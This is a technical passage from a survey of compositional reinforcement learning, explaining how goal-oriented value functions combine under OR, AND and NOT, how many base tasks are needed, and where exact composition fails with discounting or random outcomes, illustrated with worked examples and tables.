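The proof of exact composition relies on three conditions, which Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2025), in *Composition and Zero-Shot Transfer with Lattice Structures in Reinforcement Learning*, list as their assumptions:

- The dynamics are deterministic.
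- The tasks have the same dynamics, including where episodes end.
- The tasks have the same rewards before the end of an episode.

This proof fails when outcomes are random or step rewards differ, for the same reasons that the proof for OR with ordinary values does. It can also fail when tasks end in different places, because their route totals may then differ. For example, if reaching B ended the episode in task 1 but not in task 2, the best route to A might go through B only in task 2.

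If reaching a goal always ended the episode, one goal could block the agent's way to another. Nangue Tasse and colleagues avoid this in their four-room grid by adding a "stay" action. An episode ends only if the agent chooses to stay at a goal, so the agent can cross one goal on the way to another.

These conditions allow any number of reward levels. Suppose goal rewards range from 0 to 10 across a family of tasks, and A has a reward of 7 in one of them. The entry for action a and goal A at the start is then −2 + 7 = 5. Its reflection is 8 − 2 − 5 = 1, which is correct because A has a reward of 3 in the negated task, and −2 + 3 = 1. The minimum of 5 and 1 is 1, which is also the correct value for the task formed by combining the original and its negation with AND, where A has a reward of 3.

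The agent therefore solves this task exactly as the definitions specify, even though Boolean logic would make it the empty task, whose entry is −2.

For this law to hold, the smaller of R(g) and its reflection must be the lowest reward for g. That happens only if R(g) is either the lowest or the highest reward for g, so each goal can have only two reward levels. Nangue Tasse and colleagues made this distinction in a footnote to their 2020 paper, and the 2022 paper states exact composition and the Boolean algebra as separate parts of one theorem. Readers can easily miss the distinction because the method is usually called the Boolean task algebra.

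The 2020 paper also proves that the map from tasks to their goal-oriented value functions is a homomorphism, meaning that it preserves the operations. Combining two tasks and then solving the result gives the same function as solving each task and combining the solutions. Exact composition is this property for a single operation, and applying it repeatedly extends the result to formulas of any length.

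### Lattices and De Morgan algebras

Graded rewards still obey many of the laws of logic. Mathematicians have names for structures that obey some of these laws, and Nangue Tasse sets out three of them in his 2024 doctoral thesis:

| Structure | Rewards allowed | Operations | Laws added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributive lattice | Any | OR, AND | Order and grouping don't matter within a chain of ORs or ANDs; a OR a = a; a AND (a OR b) = a; AND distributes over OR, and OR over AND |
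| De Morgan algebra | Anything between a lowest and a highest task | OR, AND, NOT | NOT NOT a = a; NOT (a OR b) = (NOT a) AND (NOT b) |
| Boolean algebra | Only the lowest or the highest task's reward | OR, AND, NOT | a AND NOT a = the empty task; a OR NOT a = the universal task |

The lattice laws are properties of maximum and minimum. NOT reflects rewards between those of a lowest and a highest task, so both tasks must exist. De Morgan's law holds because this reflection reverses the order of rewards, so reflecting the larger of two rewards gives the smaller of their reflections.

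The two reward levels in a Boolean algebra can differ between goals. For example, goal A could have a reward of either 0 or 10, and goal C either 5 or 20. The 2020 paper used the same two values for every goal, but the thesis shows that this isn't necessary.

A simulated robot arm in the thesis illustrates the difference between the structures. The arm moves ten red and ten blue objects into or out of a bin, which gives 11 × 11 = 121 possible states, and it can choose to finish in any of them. With graded rewards between 0 and 1, a task such as "pack all the red objects" gives more reward the closer the final state is to the desired one. Nangue Tasse then specifies a contradiction: pack all the red objects and don't, and pack all the blue objects and don't. With graded rewards, this becomes a sensible task. The best compromise is to pack exactly half of each colour, because packing more objects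 satisfies one demand better and its opposite worse. With two-level rewards, the same formula gives a reward of 0 in every state.

The choice of lowest and highest tasks also affects what NOT means. One task in the thesis is to have all or none of the red objects in the bin. If all rewards can range from 0 to 1, its negation is to pack half of the red objects. If the highest task is instead the OR of the red and blue versions and the lowest task is their AND, the negation is to have all or none of the blue objects in the bin. The larger and smaller of two numbers have the same sum as the two numbers, so subtracting the red task's reward leaves the blue task's reward. Anyone who uses NOT with graded rewards therefore has to specify the bounds as well as the task.

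These laws concern only reward functions, so they hold for rewards at any step and for random dynamics. They let us write down a combined task, but for an agent to solve it from stored values, the thesis requires goal-reaching tasks, in which rewards differ only at the end of an episode and the dynamics are deterministic.

The 2025 paper in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* presents the same lattice framework. Nangue Tasse's master's thesis, submitted in January 2020, already contained the lattice, De Morgan and Boolean versions.

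### Adding a discount factor

The 2022 paper doesn't discount rewards, but the doctoral thesis and the 2025 paper do. With a discount factor γ below 1, a reward R(g) at a goal g that is T steps away is worth γ^T R(g), so the distance to the goal now scales its reward.

The simplest case has no step rewards and no negative goal rewards. Each entry for a reachable goal is then γ^T R(g), where T is the length of the shortest route that begins with the chosen action. As with addition, applying any of the three operations before multiplying by a positive number gives the same result as applying it afterwards, so composition remains exact. The robot arm is an example, with γ = 0.95.

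In this version, the slice for a goal with no reward is zero everywhere, as Nangue Tasse observes for the task of packing red objects, so it contains no information about how to reach that goal. Negation still works because the universal task's slice contains that information. If the highest reward is 1 and the lowest is 0, the reflection is γ^T + 0 − 0 = γ^T, the correct value for a goal that is rewarded in the negated task.

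With both discounting and step rewards, the best route to a goal can depend on the size of its reward. OR and AND are still exact, and the proof in the thesis doesn't assume that the routes are the same. Within the slice for g, two tasks differ only in the reward at g. Raising that reward can't reduce the return of any policy, so the task with the higher reward has values at least as high throughout the slice. The maximum of the two slices is therefore the slice of that task. OR assigns the same higher reward to g, so this is also the slice of the OR task. AND works the same way, with the minimum and the lower reward.

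This argument doesn't cover NOT, and an example shows that NOT can fail. Suppose γ = 0.9 and there are two routes to a goal. The short route takes one step with a reward of −2, and the long route takes three steps with zero reward. If R is the reward at the goal, the short route has a value of −2 + 0.9R and the long route has a value of 0.729R.

| Reward at the goal | Short route | Long route | Best value |
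|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.65 | 3.65 |
| 15 | 11.5 | 10.94 | 11.5 |
| 20 | 16 | 14.58 | 16 |

If rewards range from 0 to 20, the negation of a task with a reward of 15 has a reward of 5, so its true value is 3.65, but the reflection gives 16 + 0 − 11.5 = 4.5. The thesis defines goal-reaching tasks broadly enough to include this example, so its theorem for NOT needs an additional condition. Allowing only two reward levels is enough, because the reflection then swaps the lowest task's value with the highest task's. Removing either the discounting or the step rewards also works if no goal has a negative reward.

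### Earlier functions that learn every goal

Learning about many goals at once predates this work on composition. In 1993, Leslie Kaelbling introduced "dynamic goal" functions, which store the distance from each state to each goal. According to Nangue Tasse's doctoral thesis, Kaelbling's agent learned about all the goals from a single stream of experience, and in small environments it learned to reach them much faster than an agent with an ordinary value function.

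At the junction, such a function would store a distance of 2 to A, 2 to B and 4 to C. These distances don't depend on the task, so the functions for tasks 1 and 2 would be identical. Their minimum would be the same function, so it wouldn't show that C is the only desirable goal in the AND task. A goal-oriented value function also includes how much each goal is worth in the task.

An agent could store this information separately. Given the distances, the step penalty and a list of the combined task's goal rewards, it could calculate d(s,a,g) + R(g) for each goal and choose the best action. With equal step penalties, this would give the same answers as composing goal-oriented functions. The advantage of goal-oriented functions is that an agent can learn them from the task's rewards alone and then apply a formula such as "task 1 AND task 2" to them directly, without seeing a list of rewards.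 They also work when steps have different penalties, in which case the shortest route isn't always the best.

Tom Schaul and colleagues introduced universal value function approximators in 2015 to address a different problem, where there are too many states or goals for a table with a separate entry for every combination of state, goal and action. Each approximator is a single function, typically a neural network, that takes a description of the goal as an extra input, so what it learns about one goal can help with similar ones. The rewards used in training determine whether its values reflect only how to reach each goal or also what the goal is worth in a task.

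The two ideas are therefore compatible. Nangue Tasse and colleagues use such a network to learn goal-oriented functions in the object-collecting game. The network takes the current screen and an image representing the goal, and outputs a value for each action. They train it with the extended reward, so it learns both how to reach each goal and what reward the task gives for it.

A more recent method stores the routes and rewards separately. In *Learning World Value Functions with Successor Representation and Vision Models*, Frasco, Jarvis and Nangue Tasse (2026) learn one successor representation, a table of expected future visits to each state, for the whole environment. They combine this table with a separate map of rewards for each goal to construct goal-oriented functions. A vision model predicts where the rewards are. In two-dimensional navigation tasks, including some in which the agent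 could see only part of its surroundings, the method matched an oracle's performance, while standard reinforcement learning methods failed when the rewards changed.

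## How many goal-oriented value functions must be learned?

When the dynamics are deterministic and there are only two possible goal rewards, two goal-oriented value functions are enough to solve every task in a family, regardless of the number of goals. The original 2020 method needed more, and the number grew logarithmically with the number of goals.

### One base task per binary digit

Nangue Tasse and colleagues start from a known list of goals and label each goal with a string of binary digits. Each digit then defines a base task, a task the agent learns in order to combine it with others. The wanted goals of a base task are the goals with a 1 in that position. Four rooms with one goal each need two digits:

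| Base task | Top-left room | Top-right room | Bottom-left room | Bottom-right room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top (first digit) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Left (second digit) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The agent learns to reach either of the top rooms, and separately to reach either of the left rooms. All four labels are different, so a formula can pick out any one goal. For example, only the top-right room satisfies "top AND NOT left". Joining such formulas with OR gives any set of goals, and there are 16 sets:

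| Wanted goals | Tasks | Formulas (T = top, L = left) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | T AND NOT T |
| One | 4 | T AND L; T AND NOT L; L AND NOT T; NOT (T OR L) |
| Two | 6 | T; L; NOT T; NOT L; T or L but not both; both or neither |
| Three | 4 | T OR L; T OR NOT L; L OR NOT T; NOT (T AND L) |
| Four | 1 | T OR NOT T |

The goals can be numbered in any order. In his thesis, Nangue Tasse numbers the same goals in the opposite order, which makes "bottom" and "right" the base tasks. These two tasks generate the same 16 tasks.

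If two goals had the same label, every formula would include both or neither, so the agent needs at least as many labels as goals. With K base tasks, each label has K binary digits, which allows 2^K labels. The smallest sufficient K is therefore the base-2 logarithm of the number of goals, rounded up. When every label belongs to a goal, there are 2^K goals, and the 2^(2^K) combined tasks are all the subsets of those goals. In the thesis's example of a robot arm that packs red and blue objects, the goals are the 121 possible final states, and seven base tasks generate all 2^121 tasks.

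An agent that uses only OR must learn many more base tasks, one for each goal. OR can add goals to a task but never remove them, so the agent has to learn each task with a single wanted goal directly.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues report that in a version of the four rooms with 40 goals, their method needed 7 base tasks and OR alone needed 40. But their formula, which rounds down the base-2 logarithm of the number of goals and adds one, gives 6. Five binary digits make only 32 labels and six make 64, so 6 is the correct minimum, and they don't explain the seventh task. The formula is also one too high whenever the number of goals is a power of two. For four goals it gives 3, although they use 2. Rounding the logarithm up, as the thesis does, gives the right answer in both cases.

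These counts leave out the value functions of the universal and empty tasks, which NOT also uses. The agent can't always build these two from the base tasks' functions. In the four rooms, for example, the bottom-right goal has a low reward in both base tasks, so no maximum or minimum of their functions can produce its high-reward values. The agent therefore has to learn four functions for four goals, and eight for 40.

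Choosing labels also requires knowing the goals in advance. *Generalisation in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning through Logical Composition* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2022) considers an agent whose tasks arrive one at a time. An algorithm decides whether the agent can solve each new task with what it has stored or should learn it separately. If the agent should learn the task, it starts from an estimate of the best policy, which speeds up learning.

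### One function and a list of rewards

In their 2022 paper on world value functions, Nangue Tasse and colleagues show that one function is enough if the agent also knows what each goal pays in the new task. The best route to a goal is the same in every task, so changing tasks only changes the reward at the end of it. For any goal g that the agent can reach from state s,

V_new(s,g) = V_old(s,g) + R_new(g) − R_old(g)

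where V(s,g) is the largest entry for goal g over the actions in state s. The agent picks the goal with the largest new value, then takes the action that the old function ranks highest for that goal.

Suppose the agent at the junction has learned only task 1, and now has to solve task 2:

| Goal | Task 1 value at the start | Task 1 reward | Task 2 reward | Task 2 value at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
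| A | 8 | 10 | 0 | −2 |
| B | −2 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| C | 6 | 10 | 10 | 6 |

B now has the largest value. In the task 1 function, the entries for B are −2 for action a and −54 for action b, so the agent takes action a and then steps to B. It earns 8, the best possible return, although B gave no reward in the task the agent learned.

The stored function already contains the old rewards, because the value of being at a goal while pursuing it is that goal's reward. The new rewards must be obtained separately, and Nangue Tasse and colleagues suggest estimating them from experience or demonstrations. This turns the problem into supervised learning, which means predicting an answer from labelled examples.

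The correction applies only to goals the agent can still reach. After action b, the agent can't reach B, so the entry for B should stay at −54 in every task. Adding 10 would wrongly raise it to −44. This error is harmless at the junction because −44 is still far below the values of the reachable goals, but it would matter if the wrong-goal penalty were too small.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested the method in a four-room grid where the agent could end an episode in any cell. They trained one function on reaching the centre of the top-left or bottom-right room. They then gave the agent the rewards for two new tasks, reaching any hallway and reaching the bottom of the grid, and obtained policies for both with no further learning.

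To solve a formula such as "task 1 AND task 2", an agent therefore doesn't need a value function for task 2. It only needs to know the reward for each goal in task 2, which it could learn by visiting each goal once. Taking the smaller of the two tasks' rewards for each goal gives 0, 0 and 10 for A, B and C, and the correction then turns the task 1 function into the values for the AND task.

### Two functions and a set of goals

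If goals have only two possible rewards, the agent doesn't even need to add and subtract. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof prove that every goal slice in every task is a copy of a slice from the universal task or the empty task:

Q_M(s,g,a) = Q_U(s,g,a), if g is a wanted goal in task M

Q_M(s,g,a) = Q_E(s,g,a), if it is not

This holds for every state s and action a. Here Q_U and Q_E are the goal-oriented value functions of the universal and empty tasks.

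The proof builds on the previous section. If the agent can't reach g, the entry is the same in every task. If it can, the entry is the total reward along the route, which is the same in every task, plus the reward for reaching g. That last reward is either the high value, as in the universal task, or the low value, as in the empty task.

The table shows the slices at the start of the junction. Each pair gives the entries for actions a and b:

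| Goal | Universal | Empty | Task 1 | 1 AND 2 | 1 or 2 but not both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, −54 | −2, −54 | 8, −54 | −2, −54 | 8, −54 |
| B | 8, −54 | −2, −54 | −2, −54 | −2, −54 | 8, −54 |
| C | −52, 6 | −52, −4 | −52, 6 | −52, 6 | −52, −4 |
| **Largest** | **8, 6** | **−2, −4** | **8, 6** | **−2, 6** | **8, −4** |

Each entry in the last three columns is the same as the universal or the empty function's entry for that goal. Task 1, for instance, has the universal function's entries for A and C and the empty function's entry for B.

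Instead of the universal and empty tasks, the agent can learn any two tasks where each goal has the high reward in one and the low reward in the other, such as "reach A" and its negation. Tasks 1 and 2 aren't enough because C has the high reward in both, so neither function contains the −4 for C that "1 or 2 but not both" requires.

The theorem covers only two reward levels, but without discounting, the same two functions also give exact values for intermediate rewards. If a goal's reward is 70% of the way from the low level to the high one, its entry is 70% of the way from the empty entry to the universal one. With a reward of 7 for A, the entry for action a is −2 + 0.7 × 10 = 5, the value found earlier. Entries for unreachable goals are also correct, because the two functions are equal there, whereas the one-function method gets these entries wrong.

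The idea predates the 2026 paper by Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof, who credit the 2022 paper on lifelong learning with noticing that slices take only two forms. They say their own contribution is to formalise this and work out the consequences. They also note that Skill Machines, a 2024 method for tasks with several steps, already trained only two functions. In his 2024 thesis, Nangue Tasse matches the algebra of goal-oriented functions to the subsets of a set, and says this will lead to an efficient way of learning them. The abstract of the 2025 journal paper by Nangue Tasse and colleagues still describes the older approach, in which an agent first learns a set of base tasks and then composes the solutions.

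### Composing sets instead of values

The wanted goals determine which slices to use, so the agent can apply a formula to sets of goals and use the value functions only at the end. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof prove that OR, AND and NOT of tasks match union, intersection and complement in the power set of the goals (the set of all their subsets).

For "1 or 2 but not both", the agent starts with the sets {A, C} and {B, C}. Their union is {A, B, C} and their intersection is {C}. Removing the intersection from the union leaves {A, B}, so the agent uses the universal slices for A and B and the empty slice for C. The result is the last column of the table above.

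The empty slices can matter even when the agent can reach a wanted goal. In the AND task, the agent should go to C for a return of 6. If the corridor were 14 steps long, going to C would return −4, so the agent should instead enter the room and go to A or B for a return of −2. It needs the empty slices to compare these returns.

The saving in learning is easy to calculate. The old method needs two functions plus one for each binary digit:

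| Goals | Functions, base-task method | Functions, slice method |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 8 | 5 | 2 |
| 16 | 6 | 2 |
| 40 | 8 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 12 | 2 |

Each function still has an entry for every state, goal and action, so its size grows with the number of goals, although the number of functions no longer does. With 1,000 goals, the agent learns two functions instead of twelve, and each has 1,000 slices, one for each goal.

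Composition also takes less computation. For each operation in the formula, the old method calculates a maximum, minimum or reflection for every entry in the table. The new one does the logic on short lists of goals and then copies each slice once. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof estimate that the old method makes one pass over the table per binary digit, but long formulas can need more. For example, selecting the goals among 16 whose labels contain an odd number of 1s takes three "one or the other but not both" steps of four basic operations each, so the old method makes 12 passes instead of the estimated four. An agent that only needs to act can skip the copying and look up the relevant entries for its current state.

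### Tests of the two methods

Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof compared the methods in four environments. The first was a set of grids with 4, 8 or 16 goals, each in its own room. Wanted goals gave a reward of 2, and unwanted goals and ordinary steps gave −0.1. They sampled up to five tasks for each possible number of wanted goals and measured the average return over 1,000 episodes per task. Every function got the same amount of training, from 10 to 5,000 episodes, so the base-task method used more training in total.

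The slice method still had higher returns until both methods reached the optimum. Composition was faster with slices, and the gap widened as the number of goals grew.

Extra functions therefore didn't help, and they seem to have made partly trained agents perform worse. The suggested explanation is that the universal entries are always at least as high as the empty ones in fully trained functions, but not always in partly trained ones. With partly trained functions, taking a maximum or minimum can mix entries from different functions within one slice, while picking a whole slice keeps together values that the agent learned together. The experiment didn't test this explanation separately.

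The second environment was the object-collecting game, where neural networks estimated the values from images. In each of three runs, the researchers trained four networks, one each for the universal task, the empty task, collecting blue objects and collecting squares. They tested five tasks: blue, square, their OR, their AND, and blue or square but not both.

Here the base-task method reached its final return with fewer training steps per network, but it needed more steps in total because it trained four networks and the slice method trained only two. The final returns were similar.

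The fairer comparison depends on the tasks the agent will face. Four of the five tests (blue, square, OR and AND) need only the blue and square networks, so counting all four of the base-task method's networks includes two that it uses only in the fifth test. An agent that would only ever face the first four tasks might do better to learn blue and square directly. But those two base tasks don't distinguish a purple circle from a beige one, so they generate only 16 tasks, even with the universal and empty functions added. The slice method covers all 64 sets of the game's six objects.

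The other two environments involved tasks with several steps, such as delivering coffee to an office without breaking any decorations. The researchers compared three versions of Skill Machines. The original combines two functions by arithmetic, the second picks slices from the same two functions, and the third has additional base tasks.

| | Office grid | Safety Gym |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Labelled locations in a small grid | Simulated robot with continuous movement |
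| Functions trained for the base-task version | 13 | 6 |
| Test tasks | 4 | 6 |
| Independent runs | 3 | 2 |

In both environments, the three versions improved at about the same rate, and picking slices reduced composition time. The base tasks again brought no benefit. In the office grid, all three versions shared the same universal and empty functions within each run, so their results tend to rise and fall together, and their similar curves are weaker evidence than three independently trained agents would provide. The Safety Gym result comes from only two runs.

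### What is left of the algebra

Once the agent has the universal and empty value functions, the algebra only has to specify sets of goals, not produce values. The formula "blue AND square" specifies which goals to pursue, and the agent knows how to reach them because it has learned a route to each one.

The goal-oriented functions for 7 base tasks take up more space than the ordinary functions for 40. Each of the seven goal-oriented functions has 40 slices, for a total of 280. Each of the 40 ordinary functions for OR alone is the size of one slice, so together they take up as much space as a single goal-oriented function.

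Those ordinary functions can also solve AND and NOT if the agent first works out which goals are wanted. In the junction example, suppose the agent has learned "reach A", "reach B" and "reach C" as three ordinary tasks. The only wanted goal in the AND of tasks 1 and 2 is C, and the "reach C" function gives the correct values, −2 for action a and 6 for action b. The wanted goals in NOT "reach A" are B and C, so the agent takes the maximum of the "reach B" and "reach C" functions, which correctly gives 8 for a and 6 for b. The maximum is exact for OR with ordinary functions, and any task with at least one wanted goal is an OR of single-goal tasks, so only the empty task needs another function.

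This doesn't contradict the earlier proof that no formula can combine ordinary values for AND or NOT. In that proof, the formula could use only the values stored for the original tasks at the current state. Here the agent also knows each task's desired goals and has learned a separate function for every goal.

Goal-oriented learning still has the practical advantage of using the same experience for all the goals. Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that learning a goal-oriented function took a constant factor more samples than learning an ordinary one. In his thesis, Nangue Tasse confirmed that accurate goal-oriented values take longer to learn, but on one robot-arm task the goal-oriented agent started to behave well sooner than the ordinary one. He suggests that pursuing different goals made it explore better.

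To use "blue" in a formula, the agent must also know which goals are blue. In a small grid, it can store them in a list. In the object-collecting game, where goals are images, it must recognise a blue object in an image. Training a value function on the task "collect blue objects" provides this ability indirectly, because the network learns how much each goal image is worth in that task. A classifier that labels images as blue or not blue would provide the same information, and the agent would not have to learn the routes again.

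## What happens when actions have random outcomes?

The proof that goal-oriented value functions combine exactly assumes deterministic dynamics. If an action can end at any of several goals, the operations on goal slices mostly still work, but the agent can no longer find the best action by taking the largest entry. This problem can occur even on a task the agent has trained on, before it combines any value functions.

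### A value function that doesn't solve its own task

Nangue Tasse gives a counterexample in his doctoral thesis. The agent chooses once among three actions, and each action ends the episode at goal g₁, g₂ or g₃ with fixed probabilities. The reward is 1 at g₁ and g₂ and 0 at g₃, with no penalty for steps.

| Action | Chance of g₁, g₂, g₃ | Entries for g₁, g₂, g₃ | Largest entry | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
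| a₁ | 60%, 20%, 20% | 0.6, 0.2, 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| a₂ | 20%, 60%, 20% | 0.2, 0.6, 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| a₃ | 50%, 50%, 0% | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Action a₃ always ends at a rewarded goal, so its expected reward is 1. But its largest entry is only 0.5, so the agent takes a₁ or a₂ and gets an average reward of 0.8.

The table uses a wrong-goal penalty of 0, but a more realistic penalty doesn't help. With N = −10, the largest entries are −3.4 for a₁ and a₂, and −4.5 for a₃, so the agent still makes the wrong choice.

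The same numbers show that OR fails for ordinary value functions when outcomes are random, although it was the only operation they could do exactly with deterministic dynamics. Suppose the agent has learned one task where only g₁ gives a reward and another where only g₂ does. The ordinary values of the three actions are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.5 in the first task, and 0.2, 0.6 and 0.5 in the second. Taking the maximum for each action gives 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5, but the true values for OR are 0.8, 0.8 and 1.

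### Why the largest entry is wrong

Two things go wrong in this example. The first is that an action can serve several goals at once. The true value of a₃ is the sum of what it earns from g₁ and g₂, but the largest entry includes only one of them.

The best way to pursue a goal can also depend on the rewards for the other goals. If only g₁ has a reward, a₁ is the best action because it reaches g₁ more often than a₃ does. If g₂ has a reward as well, a₃ is better. The slice for g₁ can't reflect this change because it treats g₂ as a wrong goal in every task.

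Storing the chance of ending at each goal, as successor features do, lets an agent add up the rewards and find that a₃ is worth 1. The agent can still make a wrong choice earlier if its stored policies never take the right action later. Suppose it must first choose between entering the state above and skipping it, where skipping leads to g₁ with probability 0.9 and to g₃ otherwise. With a negative penalty, the policy for g₁ takes a₁ after entering, the policy for g₂ takes a₂, and the policy for g₃ takes either. Each earns 0.8 in the task that rewards g₁ and g₂. Generalised policy improvement therefore values entering at 0.8 and skipping at 0.9, so the agent skips, although entering and then taking a₃ would earn 1.

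This also rules out any other formula that uses only the goal-oriented values stored for the current state. If we remove a₃ from the environment, the entries at the earlier choice stay the same for every goal in every task, because no slice relied on a₃. But the true value of entering falls from 1 to 0.8, and skipping becomes the right action. A formula would receive the same numbers in both environments, so it would give the same answer in both and be wrong in one.

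Adding values instead of taking the maximum has the same problem. In each of the two tasks that reward only one goal, entering is worth 0.6. The maximum is 0.6 and the sum is 1.2, but the true value is 1 with a₃ and 0.8 without it.

### A very low penalty makes the agent too careful

We can safely make the wrong-goal penalty as large as we like when actions have deterministic outcomes, because an agent that can reach its goal never incurs it. But if outcomes are random, the penalty can change which route looks best.

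Suppose an agent has two routes to a goal g. Reaching g gives a reward of 10, and each step gives a reward of −1. The careful route takes seven steps and always reaches g. The risky route takes two steps, but one time in twenty it ends at another goal, which gives a reward of 0. The expected return is −7 + 10 = 3 for the careful route and −2 + 0.95 × 10 = 7.5 for the risky route.

Under the usual formula, the penalty N can be at most −77 here, so N = −95 is low enough. In the slice for g, the risky route is then worth −2 + 9.5 − 4.75 = 2.75, which is less than the careful route's 3. The agent therefore takes the careful route, giving up 4.5 in expected reward to avoid a one-in-twenty chance of an outcome that would have reduced its reward by only 10. Nangue Tasse and colleagues suggest setting N to the lowest number the computer can represent, which would make the agent avoid even a tiny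 risk.

Sometimes we want this caution. In another chapter of his thesis, Nangue Tasse trains an agent to cross a small grid where stepping into lava ends the episode. The agent learns how large the penalty for lava should be. When its moves never slip, it learns a penalty of about −1.1 and takes a short path near the lava. When they slip with probability 0.25 or 0.5, it learns a larger penalty and takes a longer path on the other side of a wall. Such caution makes sense for lava, but reaching an unwanted goal may do no harm beyond earning no reward.

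### A different best action for every set of goals

When actions have deterministic outcomes, an agent needs only one route per goal, because the best plan for any task follows one of these routes. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof prove that one route per goal can be far too few when outcomes are random. For any number of goals n, they construct an environment where each of the 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets of wanted goals has a different optimal action.

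The environment has one state where the agent chooses an action, and one action for each non-empty set of goals. The action for a set H leads to each goal in H with equal probability. Its immediate reward is −0.5/|H|², where |H| is the number of goals in H, so the penalty is larger for smaller sets. The agent then receives a reward of 1 if the goal it reaches is wanted and 0 otherwise.

With two goals there are three actions. Aiming at g₁ alone or at g₂ alone has an immediate reward of −0.5, and aiming at both has an immediate reward of −0.125:

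| Wanted goals | Aim at g₁ | Aim at g₂ | Aim at both |
|---|---|---|---|
| g₁ | **0.5** | −0.5 | 0.375 |
| g₂ | −0.5 | **0.5** | 0.375 |
| g₁ and g₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | **0.875** |

Aiming at both goals saves 0.375. If only g₁ is acceptable, the agent misses it half the time and loses 0.5, which is more than it saves. The agent never misses when either goal is acceptable.

The result depends on the minus sign, which the proof uses but the formula printed in the paper omits. With positive immediate rewards, aiming at g₁ alone would be worth 1.5 when both goals are wanted, while aiming at both would be worth only 1.125.

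The proof for any number of goals compares the action for the wanted set with every other action:

- **A larger set that includes all the wanted goals** costs less, but the agent sometimes ends at an unwanted goal. If there are k wanted goals and δ extra ones, the net loss is [(k³ − k)δ + (k² − 0.5)δ²] / [k²(k + δ)²], which is always positive.
- **A smaller set of wanted goals** also guarantees a reward of 1, but it costs more.
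- **Any other set** leaves out a wanted goal and includes an unwanted one. A set of the same size with more wanted goals would cost the same and pay more often.

So an agent that can only choose among the actions its stored policies would take needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 policies for n goals, which is 1,023 policies for 10 goals and about 1.1 trillion for 40.

Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof argue more broadly that no strategy can work in general by taking a maximum, or any other convex combination, of the values of a small set of policies. (A convex combination is a weighted average with non-negative weights.) Their environment doesn't support this claim for averages. If the agent has one ordinary value function for each single-goal task, it can average the functions for the goals it wants. In the example with two goals, this gives 0, 0 and 0.375, so the agent correctly aims at both. The same method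 finds the best action for every set of goals in their environment, with only n stored functions.

Averaging works there because the episode ends after a single action, so there are no later choices that could differ between tasks. The earlier example with a₃ is better evidence against combining a few stored functions, because it has a second decision.

The environment in the proof also has unusually many actions. A state needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 actions to have that many different best actions. A robot on a grid with four directions and a "stay" action has only five. The proposition therefore describes a worst case and doesn't establish how many policies an agent would need in an ordinary grid.

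### Which parts of the algebra survive

Nangue Tasse says in a footnote that none of the proofs in his chapter on composing goal-oriented functions use deterministic dynamics. This is correct for OR and AND because, as with discounted tasks, a higher reward at g can't lower any value in the slice for g, whether or not outcomes are random.

NOT is also exact if goals have only two possible rewards, because the reflection still replaces the universal task's slice with the empty task's, or the reverse.

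With intermediate rewards, however, NOT can fail. The routes from the earlier example show this. With N = −95, their values in the slice for g depend on what g pays:

| Reward at g | Careful route | Risky route | Best value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7 | −6.75 | −6.75 |
| 3 | −4 | −3.9 | −3.9 |
| 7 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 10 | 3 | 2.75 | 3 |

If rewards range from 0 to 10, negating a task where g has a reward of 7 produces a task where g has a reward of 3, with a true value of −3.9. The reflection gives 3 − 6.75 − 0 = −3.75. The error is small, but it shows that the proof for NOT needs determinism. That proof relies on an earlier theorem that the best route to a goal is the same in every task. The proof of that theorem assumes that an agent pursuing a reachable goal will get there, which isn't guaranteed when outcomes are random.

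Determinism matters most in the last step, when the agent recovers the ordinary values by taking the largest entry over all goals. The thesis's proof of this step explicitly uses deterministic dynamics. It has to swap the order of a maximum over goals and an average over next states, which can change the result when more than one next state is possible.

Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof prove that two functions are enough when the dynamics are deterministic, and they present their environment as a case where this need not hold. But with two reward levels, every goal-oriented function still consists of slices from the universal and empty tasks, whatever the dynamics. Selecting slices therefore gives the correct goal-oriented function, though the agent can no longer work out from it how to act optimally.

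### The performance guarantee

Nangue Tasse and colleagues give a bound on the loss in their 2022 paper on lifelong learning, and the thesis states it in full. In their method, an agent facing a new task first finds out which goals it rewards. It then looks for a logical formula that describes the task in terms of the tasks it has already learned, combines their goal-oriented functions accordingly, and acts greedily on the result. If π is the resulting policy, then for every state and action

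Q*(s,a) − Q^π(s,a) ≤ (2/(1 − γ)) [ (m + k) R_Δ + ε ]

The terms are:

- **Q*** is the optimal value function of the new task, and **Q^π** is the value of following π in it.
- **γ** is the discount factor, which must be below 1.
- **m** is 0 if the formula selects exactly the right goals, and 1 otherwise.
- **k** is 0 if the task's reward function is the same as the extended reward function for some single goal, and 1 otherwise.
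- **R_Δ** is the difference between the highest and lowest rewards.
- **ε** is the largest error in the stored values.

With deterministic dynamics, a second bound limits the difference between the composed values themselves and the optimal values to m R_Δ + ε, or to ε if the formula is right.

With random outcomes, k makes the guarantee much weaker. The extended reward function for g gives the lowest possible reward at every goal except g. A task can match this function only if it has at most one wanted goal, so k is 1 for every task with two or more wanted goals. For those tasks, the bound is 2R_Δ/(1 − γ) even with a perfect formula and perfectly learned values.

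This bound is too large to be informative. If every reward, including the zeros after an episode ends, lies between the lowest and highest levels, no policy can be worse than another by more than R_Δ/(1 − γ). With rewards from 0 to 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 200, but the largest possible loss is 100. The actual loss in the example with three actions is 0.2.

The bound comes from the guarantee for generalised policy improvement, which depends on how similar the new task is to one the agent has already solved. Here, each solved task rewards reaching only one goal, g. If the new task also rewards a second goal, the two reward functions differ by R_Δ at that goal, and the proof assumes that this difference could matter at every step.

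The bound can be informative for a task with one wanted goal, where it falls to 2ε/(1 − γ). But the proof assumes that the wrong-goal penalty equals the reward for an unwanted goal. If the penalty is much lower, the method can fail even on a single-goal task, as in the example of the careful and risky routes.

### Experiments with slipping

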